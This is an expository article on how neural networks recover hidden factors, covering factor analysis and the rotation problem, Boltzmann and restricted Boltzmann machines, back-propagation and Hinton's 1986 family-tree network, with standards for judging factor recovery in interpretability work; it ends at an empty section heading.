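# Recovering hidden factors with neural networks, from parallel distributed processing to sparse autoencoders

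## What a hidden factor is and what it means to recover one

A hidden factor, or latent factor, is a variable that helps produce a set of data but does not appear in it. For example, a teacher's mark book records marks for reading, spelling and arithmetic but not verbal ability, which may largely explain why pupils who read well also spell well. Psychologists have inferred such factors from such records since 1904. In the 1980s the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, psychologists and computer scientists who first came together in San Diego, took up a similar task with neural networks. In the group's family-tree network of 1986, some units came to represent a person's generation, which nobody had labelled in the data. Researchers now look for hidden factors inside large language models, often with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express a model's internal activity as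 a sum of a few learned directions.

What counts as recovering a factor is less obvious than it sounds, and the older statistical method already shows why.

### Factor analysis and the rotation problem

Factor analysis began with test scores and school marks. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared children's ability to distinguish sensations, such as musical pitches, with how clever their teachers and schoolmates thought they were. In one village school, all nine correlations between the two kinds of measure were positive. Spearman attributed the correlations among different intellectual activities to "some common fundamental Function". In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) dropped the restriction to one common factor and used the data to determine how many factors a set of tests needed.

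In modern notation the model is

x = Λz + ε

Here x is the list of one person's observed scores and z is the list of that person's values on the latent factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading is how much a score rises when the factor rises by one. ε (epsilon) is noise specific to each test, such as a lucky guess. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) sets out the usual version, in which the factors have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with one another, and the noise is uncorrelated with the factors and from test to test. Two different tests can then vary together only through the factors they share. Their covariance is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over all the factors.

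This is a generative model, a procedure for producing data from latent factors. It produces an artificial pupil's scores by drawing a value for each factor, weighting the values by the loadings, and adding noise.

Now take four tests and two factors. Reading and spelling load only on verbal ability, arithmetic and geometry only on numerical ability, and every loading is 1 or 0. A second analyst prefers other axes, turned by 45 degrees. Her first factor is general ability, the sum of the two original factors divided by √2. Her second is a slant towards numbers, which is numerical minus verbal ability, again divided by √2. These are the two sets of loadings, with 1/√2 rounded to 0.71:

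| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General | Slant towards numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Spelling | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Geometry | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the first account, the covariance of reading and spelling is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. In the second, it is 0.71 × 0.71 + (−0.71) × (−0.71), which is 0.5 + 0.5, again 1. For reading and arithmetic, the covariance is 0 in the first account and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second. The two accounts also agree on the covariance of every other pair and on the variance of each test. The new factors still have mean zero, variance one and no correlation, as the model requires. However many scores the analysts collect, they cannot tell from the covariances whether children differ in verbal and numerical ability or in general ability and slant.

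The loadings and factors can be rotated together by any angle, not only 45 degrees, without changing their product. For any rotation matrix M, the product of M and its transpose Mᵀ is the identity, so Λz equals (ΛM)(Mᵀz), a new table of loadings applied to new factors. Hitchcock notes in *More about Factor Analysis* that infinitely many loading tables are equally good. Shalizi asks, if the factors can be rotated freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Thurstone had already called the choice of a reference axis "statistically arbitrary" and held that a unique solution needs additional criteria.

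One such criterion is the shape of the factors' distribution. If the factors are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow the bell curve, nothing in the data distinguishes one rotation from another, because a cloud of independent Gaussian values looks the same from every angle. By Maxwell's theorem, no other distribution of independent variables has this property. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) builds on this result. Suppose that most pupils are average on both abilities and a few stand out, usually on only one. On a plot, the pupils form streaks along the verbal and numerical axes, and an analyst can turn the axes until they lie along the streaks. Varimax, a rotation method that psychologists have used since 1958, does roughly this. Rohe and Zeng prove that it recovers independent factors whose distributions have heavier tails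 than the bell curve, as any factor's does if the factor is zero more than five times in six. Whether the factors can be recovered uniquely therefore depends on what one may assume about them as well as on how much data one has.

Even a unique best fit can mislead about how the data arose. If a single factor lies behind all the tests, the covariance of any two tests is the product of their loadings. For any four tests, the covariance of the first and second times that of the third and fourth must then equal the covariance of the first and fourth times that of the second and third. Spearman found this pattern, to a good approximation, in school grades and concluded that a general intelligence existed. In 1914 Godfrey Thomson responded with a model that has no general factor. Each test draws on a random sample from a huge pool of small, independent abilities, and the tests correlate because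 their samples overlap. Thomson generated artificial scores with a deck of cards and 5,220 dice. Shalizi repeated the exercise by computer with 50 people, 11 tests and 500 abilities, then fitted a single factor. The factor accounted for 42 per cent of the variance, and a standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.24). Over 200 repetitions, that test had little or no power to detect that the model was wrong.

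### Hidden units

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and each connection has a weight. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adding the results and passing the sum through a fixed function, often a threshold or an S-shaped curve. Training adjusts the weights. In many networks the units form layers, and signals run from one layer to the next.

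In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) distinguish input units, which receive the data, from output units, which deliver the response. The remaining units are hidden, meaning that they connect only to other units in the network and are "not 'visible' to outside systems". The data fix what an input or output unit means, because someone has decided, for example, that one unit carries the reading score and another the predicted grade. No one makes that decision for a hidden unit. What it represents depends on its connections, so it can change as training changes the weights.

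Suppose we feed the four test scores to a network with two hidden units that each output a weighted sum of the scores. The first unit has a weight of 0.5 on reading and on spelling and zero on the other two, so its activation is verbal ability plus a little averaged noise. This activation closely resembles the statistician's factor, but it is an effect of the scores, whereas verbal ability in factor analysis is a presumed cause of them. The factor's role in the model is assumed, but its value for any one child remains uncertain. Hinton's *Learning multiple layers of representation* (2007) explains that one can work out only a probability distribution over the factor values that might have produced a given set of observations. We can calculate the hidden unit's activation exactly, but we still have to find out what it represents.

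Hidden units and hidden factors can coincide in networks that have top-down connections for generating data, which Hinton also reviews. The hidden units in these networks serve as the latent variables of a generative model. In an ordinary network that turns inputs into outputs, researchers have to demonstrate that a unit matches a factor.

### Local and distributed representation

A network's internal representation of an input is the pattern of hidden-unit activity that the input produces. *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in the 1986 volumes, compares two basic forms this representation can take. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

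Their example is the position of a dot on a square. A local code divides the square into a 10 by 10 grid of zones and assigns one unit to each. A dot turns on exactly one of the 100 units, and the code distinguishes ten positions as the dot moves straight across the square. A distributed code gives the same 100 units larger, circular zones, scattered at random, each with a radius of a fifth of the square's side. Each unit alone locates the dot only roughly, because its circle covers about an eighth of the square. But a dot near the middle turns on a dozen units, and only a small region lies inside all of those circles and outside the others. As a dot moves straight across the middle of the square, it enters or leaves a circle roughly 70 times, and the code changes nearly every time. However, when many dots are close together, it is no longer possible to tell from the active units which combination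 of positions produced them.

Hinton and colleagues also valued distributed codes because they extend what a network learns about one thing to similar things. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, then a weight change that stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions also raises the network's estimate of how likely gorillas are to like them. With one unit per animal, the designer would have to add a separate mechanism to generalize in this way.

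Factors can't always be read off individual units in a network. In the distributed code for the dot, for example, no single unit represents the dot's horizontal position. But a code that is distributed over items can still have a separate unit for each factor. In the small network for school tests, each pupil is represented by a pattern over both hidden units, and each unit helps represent every pupil, so the code is distributed. Even so, one unit could track verbal ability and the other numerical ability.

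### Four standards of recovery

Suppose training had instead produced one hidden unit that computes general ability and another that computes the slant towards numbers, with activations G and S. Verbal ability could still be calculated from these activations because, apart from noise, it equals 0.71G − 0.71S. Numerical ability equals 0.71G + 0.71S. Whether this network has recovered verbal ability depends on the standard used for recovery.

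A factor is *decodable* when a simple function can read its value from the hidden layer. Verbal ability is decodable because a weighted sum of two activations, a very simple function, gives its value. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. If the function didn't have to be simple, a powerful enough decoder could do that processing itself, and we would wrongly credit the eye with recognising the object. Researchers usually test whether a factor is decodable with a probe, a small model trained with labels to predict a named factor from the activations.

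A factor is *aligned* when one unit, or one direction of the hidden layer, represents only that factor. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, and it counts towards alignment only if the method that picked it out did not use the factor's labels. Without this condition, any factor that a weighted sum can decode would be aligned, because someone who had its labels could find a direction for it. Verbal ability is not aligned here, because G and S both mix it with numerical ability. The direction 0.71G − 0.71S decodes verbal ability, but it does not count if it was found using the pupils' verbal scores.

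Trained networks can also recover latent variables without representing each one in its own unit. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) trained networks to classify artificial data with known latent variables. The encoder had as many output units as there were latent variables, and each set-up was run from ten random starts. In every set-up, the encoder recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture, so a weighted sum of the units' outputs could closely approximate each one. Single units matched single latent variables only in the set-up where the latent variables were sparse (mostly near zero) and the units could not go negative. When either condition was missing, the units remained mixtures of latent variables.

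Factors are *identifiable* when the data and the model's assumptions fix them uniquely, apart from their order and scale. It doesn't matter whether the verbal factor comes first or second, or whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) expresses this as φ(a) = PDc, where the learned representation φ(a) may differ from the true concepts c only by a reordering P and a rescaling D. Identifiability is a property of the problem, so inspecting one trained network cannot establish it. If verbal and numerical ability are Gaussian, they are not identifiable, even in a network that happens to give each a unit, because another training run could end with G and S and fit equally well. The same paper warns that sparsity alone does not guarantee identifiability, since several different sparse decompositions can score about equally on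 a sparse autoencoder's training objective.

A factor is *used* when changing its representation changes the output as a change in the factor should. Suppose the school network predicts an essay mark that depends only on verbal ability, with output weights of 0.71 on G and −0.71 on S. Raising both G and S by 0.71 increases the decoded numerical ability by one and leaves the predicted mark unchanged. Raising G by 0.71 and lowering S by 0.71 increases both the decoded verbal ability and the predicted mark by one. A probe would find both abilities in this hidden layer, but the output depends only on verbal ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes more generally that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later steps never access.

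Some definitions of use are less strict. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, requires only that task performance drop when an experimenter removes the information from the activations. A drop is weaker evidence than a shift of the predicted size and direction, because a crude removal can damage other things the network depends on.

These standards can apply either to a factor of the world, such as a child's ability, or to a variable inside a network. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the state of the world from the internal state, which is needed to make sense of errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that judges whether two inputs are the same and gets some pairs wrong. For those pairs, its internal variable has the value "same" although the inputs differ. A researcher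 who correctly reads this value from the network would still be wrong to conclude that the inputs are the same.

To check whether a network has recovered the factors that produced its data, experimenters need to know what those factors are. They can ensure this by building the factors into artificial data. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that such ground-truth factors make recovery measurable, though success on them does not show that a method will work on real language. Without known factors, a correct description of a network can still suggest a wrong account of its data. For example, if a network with one hidden unit is trained to reproduce the scores that Shalizi simulated from Thomson's model, the unit may well follow overall performance. A probe could read the unit, and changing it would move all the predicted scores together, but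 the data came from 500 independent abilities, none of them general.

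## Boltzmann machines: hidden units as explanations of the data, 1983 to 1986

Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and their coworkers developed the Boltzmann machine between 1983 and 1985. Its hidden units are the latent variables of a generative model, like the factors in factor analysis, and training determines what each stands for.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, wanted a network that would produce examples with the same probabilities as in its training data. To interpret an example, the network finds values of its internal variables that would generate it. Given only part of an example, it finds values that would generate that part and uses them to produce the rest.

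In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) illustrates interpretation with a line drawing of a solid object. Each line could depict many different edges in space, because the drawing doesn't show the depth of the line's ends. In his thought experiment, each visible unit stands for a possible line and each hidden unit for a possible edge. Hidden units inhibit each other if their edges would produce the same line, since a viewer can see only one of those edges at a time. They support each other if their edges join in space, especially at right angles. A set of active hidden units that satisfies these constraints well is an interpretation of the drawing. Hinton chose the meaning of every hidden unit himself, and it is harder to learn useful meanings from the drawings alone.

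### Energy and chance

Each unit of a Boltzmann machine is either on (1) or off (0), and every link works equally in both directions. A single number, the energy, measures how badly the current states violate the constraints that the weights express:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ θᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and θᵢ (theta) is the threshold of unit i, which is added to the energy when the unit is on. The first sum runs over all pairs of units and the second over all units. A weight of 3 between two active units lowers the energy by 3.

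The physicist John Hopfield had used the same kind of energy in 1982 to build a memory. His units always switched to whichever state gave the lower energy, so the network came to rest in a nearby minimum, which held a stored item. An interpretation calls for the best minimum, which may not be the nearest one. Ackley and colleagues therefore made the units random. A unit turns on with probability

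p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the energy that the network saves by having the unit on, and T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. If ΔE is 2, the unit turns on with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.62 at a temperature of 4. Because units sometimes make the worse choice, the network can climb out of a poor minimum.

If the network runs for long enough, it reaches thermal equilibrium. The units keep switching, but the probability of each overall state stops changing and is proportional to e^(−E/T). These probabilities form the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which gives the machine its name. To reach equilibrium faster, Ackley and colleagues started at a high temperature and lowered it in steps, similar to how metalworkers anneal metal.

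### Learning with and without the data

Let P(V) be the probability of a pattern V on the visible units in the data, and P′(V) its probability when the network runs freely. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch by

G = Σ P(V) ln [P(V) / P′(V)]

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Minimizing G also makes the training data as probable as possible under the model.

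Each learning cycle has two phases. In the clamped phase, the program fixes the visible units in the pattern of one training example and lets the hidden units switch until they reach equilibrium. It then counts how often each pair of linked units is on together. After doing this for every example, it has an average frequency p for each pair. In the free phase, the program releases the visible units too, lets the whole network reach equilibrium, and counts again to obtain p′. It then changes each weight by

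Δw = ε(p − p′)

where ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. A weight rises if its two units are on together more often with the data present than without, and falls in the opposite case.

This local rule works, surprisingly, even though the best value of one weight depends on all the others. Under the Boltzmann distribution, raising a weight by a small amount δ (delta) lowers by δ the energy of every state in which both its units are on, which adds δ/T to the log probability of those states. But probabilities must add up to 1, so every state also loses the average gain, p′δ/T. Averaged over the training examples and the hidden states that go with them, the net gain in log probability is (p − p′)δ/T, and G falls by the same amount. The other weights affect the result only through p and p′, which the program can measure at the two units.

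The free phase also helps keep two parts of the network from modelling each other instead of the outside world. Hinton and Sejnowski describe this risk in their chapter of the volumes by Rumelhart and McClelland. They point out that a unit deep inside a network has no information about whether the signals from its neighbours reflect the data or merely the other weights. Subtracting p′ removes the correlations that the network produces by itself.

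### The parity example

Suppose the training data contain four patterns over three visible units, 110, 101, 011 and 000, each a quarter of the time. The number of active units is always even, so any two units determine the third. Yet each unit is on half the time, and each pair is on together a quarter of the time, as with three independent coin flips. Factor analysis would find no factors here, because it works from the covariances between units, which are all zero.

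A Boltzmann machine with only the three visible units cannot find the regularity either. With all weights and thresholds at zero, it produces all eight possible patterns equally often. Then p and p′ are both 0.25 for every pair, so the learning rule changes nothing. Half of the patterns the network produces never occur in the data, and G stays at ln 2, or 0.69. Ackley and colleagues note that G has no poor local minima without hidden units, so this is the best such a network can do.

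Hinton and Sejnowski add a hidden unit that comes on only when the first two units are both on. The four patterns become 1101, 1010, 0110 and 0000. The first two units can now excite the third, while the hidden unit inhibits it strongly enough to overrule them when both are on. The following energy achieves this, with h as the state of the hidden unit and A as any positive number:

E = A(s₁ + s₂ − s₃ − 2h)²

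The hidden unit acts as the carry in binary addition, where one plus one makes zero, carry one. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, multiplying out the bracket leaves only thresholds and pairwise weights, as a Boltzmann machine requires. The weights are 2A from each of the first two units to the third, −2A between the first two, 4A from each of them to the hidden unit, and −4A from the hidden unit to the third. The four extended patterns have zero energy, and every other combination has energy of at least A. With A = 5 and a temperature of 1, only about 1.2 per cent of the patterns the network generates have an odd number of active visible units, and G falls to about 0.01.

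However, the hidden unit need not detect this pattern. Hinton and Sejnowski counted six ways of using the unit, but there are at least eight, because it can be on for only one of the four patterns or off for only one. By symmetry, all eight networks capture the regularity in the data equally well, but the hidden unit represents something different in each.

### The encoder experiments

Ackley and colleagues tested the learning rule on the encoder problem, in which the best solution is easy to recognize but hard to find. In the 4-2-4 version, two groups of four visible units have no links to each other, and both connect to the same two hidden units. Each of the four training patterns turns on one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second. The hidden units must therefore carry the identity of the active unit from one group to the other. Two binary units have only four joint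 states, so each pattern needs its own code (00, 01, 10 or 11).

All weights started at zero. Inhibition developed first, until usually only one unit in each visible group was on at a time. The hidden units then formed similar links to matching units in the two groups, but two inputs usually ended up with the same code while another code went unused. Resolving these conflicts took longest. Inputs that shared a code were often on together in the free phase but rarely in the clamped phase, so the learning rule made them inhibit each other, and their codes diverged.

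The network found four different codes in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 cycles and at most 1,810. The 8-3-8 version, which also has no codes to spare, was harder. It found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs, after a median of 1,570 cycles, and had found seven in the other four when training stopped at 4,000 cycles. Solutions with seven codes are far more numerous than solutions with eight and fit almost as well. Spare capacity helped a 40-10-40 network, which had nearly twice as many hidden units as it strictly needed and eventually completed 98.6 per cent of the patterns correctly when given one half.

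Any assignment of the four codes to the four inputs in the 4-2-4 problem is equally good. Because all the inputs are equally frequent, a trained network fits the data exactly as well if we exchange two units in the first group, together with their weights, and do the same with their counterparts in the second. Such exchanges can produce all 24 possible assignments. Exchanging the two hidden units, or reversing on and off for either of them, only relabels the code. These relabelings account for a factor of eight, so only three solutions really differ.

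For example, suppose the inputs are a small red ball, a small blue ball, a large red ball and a large blue ball. The "mixed" unit in the table is on for the small blue and large red balls.

| Ball | Units for size and colour | Units for size and mixed | Units for colour and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| Small blue | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| Large red | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| Large blue | 11 | 10 | 10 |

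In the last network, neither hidden unit represents size, and no weighted sum of the two can recover it, because large balls have the codes 01 and 10 and small ones have 00 and 11. The network still depends entirely on its hidden units, because they are the only connection between the visible groups. Training starts from zero weights and treats all the inputs alike, so chance alone determines which solution the network learns, and about one run in three should end without a unit for size.

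One extra hidden unit removes this ambiguity. In 200 runs of a 4-3-4 encoder, the network always eventually found codes that differed from one another in at least two places. Only two sets of four three-bit codes meet this condition, those with an even number of active units and those with an odd number. In both sets, one hidden unit separates the balls by size, another by colour and the third by the mixed category, which people would be unlikely to name. The solution is therefore unique except for which unit makes each split and which side of the split turns it on.

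Hinton and Sejnowski also tried a problem with a more natural hidden cause. One row of eight visible units showed a random pattern, and a second row showed the same pattern either unmoved or shifted one place to the left or right, with wrap-around. Three further visible units gave the type of shift during training. No single unit in either row carries any information about the shift, so the network needed hidden units that respond to combinations. Most of its 24 hidden units became sensible detectors of this kind, each supplying local evidence about the shift, while five did almost nothing. One detector, for example, responded to the fourth unit of the first row together with the fifth of the second, and supported a right shift. When the network inferred the shift from the two rows, it was right 50 per cent of the time for patterns with one active unit and 89 per cent for patterns with five.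 Guessing would give 33 per cent.

### Why learning was slow

The shift network needed 9,000 learning cycles and had to settle to equilibrium 40 times in each. Even the 4-2-4 encoder settled 16 times per cycle, so it took 1,760 settlings in a median run to learn four patterns. For the 8-3-8 encoder the figure is about 50,000.

Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann machine*, explains that the learning signal is also very noisy because it is the difference between two estimates, each from random samples. Large weights create high energy barriers, which can keep the network from reaching equilibrium in the time allowed. p and p′ are then no longer the quantities that the rule requires. Hinton and Sejnowski saw several networks learn well at first and then deteriorate dramatically for this reason. They could prevent this by making all weights decay slowly towards zero, but smaller weights cannot make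 the probabilities of similar patterns very different, so the network makes more errors.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) calls the original Boltzmann machine theoretically interesting but "initially of limited use".

### Harmony theory and the restricted Boltzmann machine

The design that later made Boltzmann machines practical came from another chapter of the PDP volumes. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, presented harmony theory, a mathematical account of how a mind fills in missing information, such as the hidden parts of a partly covered word. A harmony network has two layers. Units in the lower layer describe the situation, for example which letter occupies each position. Each unit in the upper layer, which Smolensky called a knowledge atom, stores a fragment of a familiar pattern,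 such as W in first place and A in second. The network looks for states with high harmony:

H = Σ σa(r·k/|k| − κ)

The sum runs over the atoms. For each one, σ (sigma) is its strength, a is 1 if it is active and 0 if not, and k is its stored pattern, with +1 or −1 for each feature it covers and 0 for the others. The list r holds the current features, each +1 or −1. The product r·k counts agreements minus disagreements, and |k| is the number of features the atom covers. The constant κ (kappa) sets how good a match must be. If κ is 0.6, an active atom that covers four features adds 0.4 times its strength when all four match. When only three match, it subtracts 0.1 times its strength, so harmony is higher with the atom inactive. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(H/T), so harmony is energy with the sign reversed.

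Smolensky allowed links only between the two layers. A pair of extra atoms in the upper layer can replace any link within the lower layer, and he accepted the additional units to get a network that people could analyse. He warned that networks with unrestricted connections might compute in ways that are "completely inscrutable to the theorist". He noted that his machine was in one sense a Boltzmann machine with connections only between two layers. But the learning procedure he analysed changes only the strengths of the atoms and leaves their patterns fixed. Combining his two-layer network with the Boltzmann learning rule gives the restricted Boltzmann machine, whose hidden units can acquire new meanings.

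The restriction makes the clamped phase much faster. With no links among the hidden units, each one's probability of being on depends only on the visible units, so the whole hidden layer reaches equilibrium in a single step. However, hidden units can no longer inhibit each other directly, as the units for rival edges do in Hinton's line drawing example.

The free phase still takes many steps, and in 2002 Hinton published a shortcut called contrastive divergence. The program starts from a training example and updates all the hidden units. It then updates all the visible units, which produces a "reconstruction" of the example, and updates the hidden units once more. It uses the pair frequencies from the reconstruction in place of p′. This only approximates the original rule, but Hinton reports that it works well in practice.

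Netflix used restricted Boltzmann machines with a single hidden layer, combined with other methods, to predict which films its users would like. For images and speech, researchers stacked the machines, training each one on the hidden activity of the one before. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this procedure picked up structures such as corners in images without any labels. Researchers then fine-tuned the whole stack on labelled examples using back-propagation, a method that passes errors backwards through the layers. Hinton says these stacks were influential from 2006 to 2011. He compares them to an enzyme because they helped researchers move to deep learning and were no longer needed afterwards.

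## Back-propagation and the family-tree network, 1986

A Boltzmann machine learns slowly because it has to estimate its learning signal from random samples. Back-propagation computes the signal exactly, in one pass forwards through a network and one pass backwards. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented the method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986) and noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it. Hinton adds Paul Werbos to the list in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989).

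Back-propagation needs a desired output for every input, such as a grade for every list of test scores. The hidden units only have to help the network produce the right outputs, whereas in a Boltzmann machine they have to account for how the inputs arose.

### How error reaches a hidden unit

In the simplest version, signals run only upwards through the layers, from the inputs to the outputs. The total input to unit j is the usual weighted sum:

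xⱼ = Σ yᵢwⱼᵢ

Here yᵢ is the activation of unit i in a lower layer, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j. The sum includes a bias, which is the weight from an extra unit that is always on. An S-shaped curve then turns the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

When the signals have reached the top, the program compares each output with its desired value dⱼ. The total error is

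E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. To reduce E, the program needs to know how fast it changes with each weight, which is the derivative ∂E/∂w. For a weight into an output unit, the chain rule gives this in three steps:

∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ × yᵢ

The term yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is the slope of the S-shaped curve. A hidden unit has no desired value, so the first step does not work for it. But it can affect the error only through the units it feeds, and the program already knows ∂E/∂x for those. It multiplies each of these values by the connecting weight and adds the results:

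∂E/∂yᵢ = Σ ∂E/∂xⱼ × wⱼᵢ

The program can then apply the second and third steps to the hidden unit and move down to the next layer. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units, with a weight of 2 to the first and −1 to the second, and all three have an activation of 0.5. The first output should be 1 and the second 0. Then ∂E/∂x is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125 for the first output unit and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the second. For the hidden unit, ∂E/∂y is 2 × (−0.125) + (−1) × 0.125 = −0.375. The negative sign means a higher activation of the hidden unit would reduce the error on this example. The program therefore raises the hidden unit's weights from input units that are on and does not change its weights from those that are off.

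Another example may push the same unit's activation down. Over many examples, these pushes determine which inputs turn the unit on. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Earlier networks called perceptrons also had units between input and output, but people fixed the connections into those units by hand, so training could not change what the units represented.

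The full rule for changing a weight is

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + αΔw(t−1)

where t counts sweeps through the training examples, ε is the step size, as in the Boltzmann rule, and α (alpha) is the fraction of the previous change that carries over. The carry-over speeds up learning in the way that a rolling ball gathers pace down a slope.

Because the procedure is deterministic, two hidden units that started with the same connections and weights would remain identical. Training therefore has to start from small random weights, and chance helps determine which role each unit ends up with. Training could also get stuck at a poor solution, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that this happened very rarely, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Hinton later explained that there are usually many qualitatively different perfect solutions. This makes it easier to find one, but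 it also means that two networks with perfect scores can have quite different hidden units.

A small network in the *Nature* paper illustrates both points. It has to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input provides any evidence of symmetry, so the network needs hidden units, and it solved the problem with two after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit has weights of equal size and opposite sign from mirror-image inputs. A symmetrical pattern therefore cancels out and leaves both hidden units off, which allows the output unit to come on. The weights on each side of the middle are in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern can cancel out. The two hidden units have the same weights with the signs reversed, and each responds to half of the asymmetrical patterns, so neither represents symmetry by itself. The network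 would work equally well with the sizes 1, 2 and 4 assigned to the three pairs of inputs in any of the six possible orders.

### The family-tree task

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) asked whether hidden units would come to represent the features that people use to describe a subject. He started from two theories of meaning, one that treats a concept as a set of features and one that defines it by its relationships to other concepts. He gave a network only relationships and looked for features in its hidden units.

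The data came from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people in each. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer is married to Charles.

The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and has to turn on the output units for the right people, here Jennifer and Margaret. There are twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Of the possible questions, 104 have an answer. Eight of these have two, because Colin, Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two aunts and two uncles, so papers that count every answer separately report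 112 facts.

Each person and each relationship has its own input unit. Colin's input pattern has no more in common with his sister's than with that of an Italian grandfather, and Hinton chose this code to remove every clue about which features matter. The network has five layers:

| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for people and 12 for relationships |
| First hidden layer | 6 for the person and 6 for the relationship |
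| Second hidden layer | 12, which combine the person and the relationship |
| Third hidden layer | 6 |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer |

All the network's information about the person in the question passes through the six person units, so the network cannot give each of the 24 people a separate hidden unit.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions for 1,500 sweeps. By the end, the output units for the right answers always had activations above 0.8 and all the others were below 0.2.

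### What the person units encoded

Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so the activation of a person unit depends on a single weight and the unit's bias. Hinton could see what a person unit encoded by drawing its 24 incoming weights, with white rectangles for positive weights and black ones for negative weights. Deeper layers are harder to read this way, and other researchers soon turned to cluster analysis for them. The abstract for Hinton's June 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol describes the network as a tiny language model and an ancestor of today's large ones, and says it was small enough for people to see what features it had learned.

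Unit 1 mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same activation pattern as the Italian in the same place in the other tree. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. The training data did not label anyone's generation or indicate that there were three generations. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

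With these features, the network can replace many separate facts with a few general rules, which Hinton calls micro-inferences. For example, the father of someone in the middle generation belongs to the oldest generation, and the father of an Italian is Italian. For the question about Colin's aunts, such rules imply that the answer is an English woman one generation above Colin. This narrows the 24 people to Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. The network must still exclude Victoria, who is Colin's mother.

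### Why no person unit encoded sex

The sex of the person in the question also helps determine which relationships that person can have, since only a woman in these trees can have a husband, but none of the six person units encoded it. Hinton's explanation is that all twelve relationship words already fix the sex of the person in the answer. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of that person.

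Christopher and Penelope show why this is enough. They have the same son and daughter, and the only other relatives the network has to learn for them are Christopher's wife and Penelope's husband. If the network gave both of them the same internal pattern, "wife" would still lead to Penelope and "husband" to Christopher. Colin and Charlotte could share a pattern too, because the network only has to find Colin's sister and Charlotte's brother.

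Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse", which does not reveal the sex of the answer, would create more pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, later tried this with a different kind of model, which represents each person by a short list of numbers. They replaced the twelve relationships with six that do not specify sex, such as spouse, child and sibling. With two numbers per person, the model gave identical codes to Christopher and Penelope, to Andrew and Christine, and to Colin and Charlotte. It therefore identified each of these people as their own spouse or sibling, as well as the spouse or sibling of the correct person, and made 14 errors on the 112 facts. With three numbers per person, it made none. The third number does not necessarily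 represent sex, but the model had to distinguish husbands from wives and brothers from sisters to answer these questions correctly.

A trained network may therefore lack a factor that helped produce its data, because its task does not require that factor. The experimenter's choice of relationship words changes what a network has to learn about the two families, even though the families stay the same.

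### How strong the evidence is

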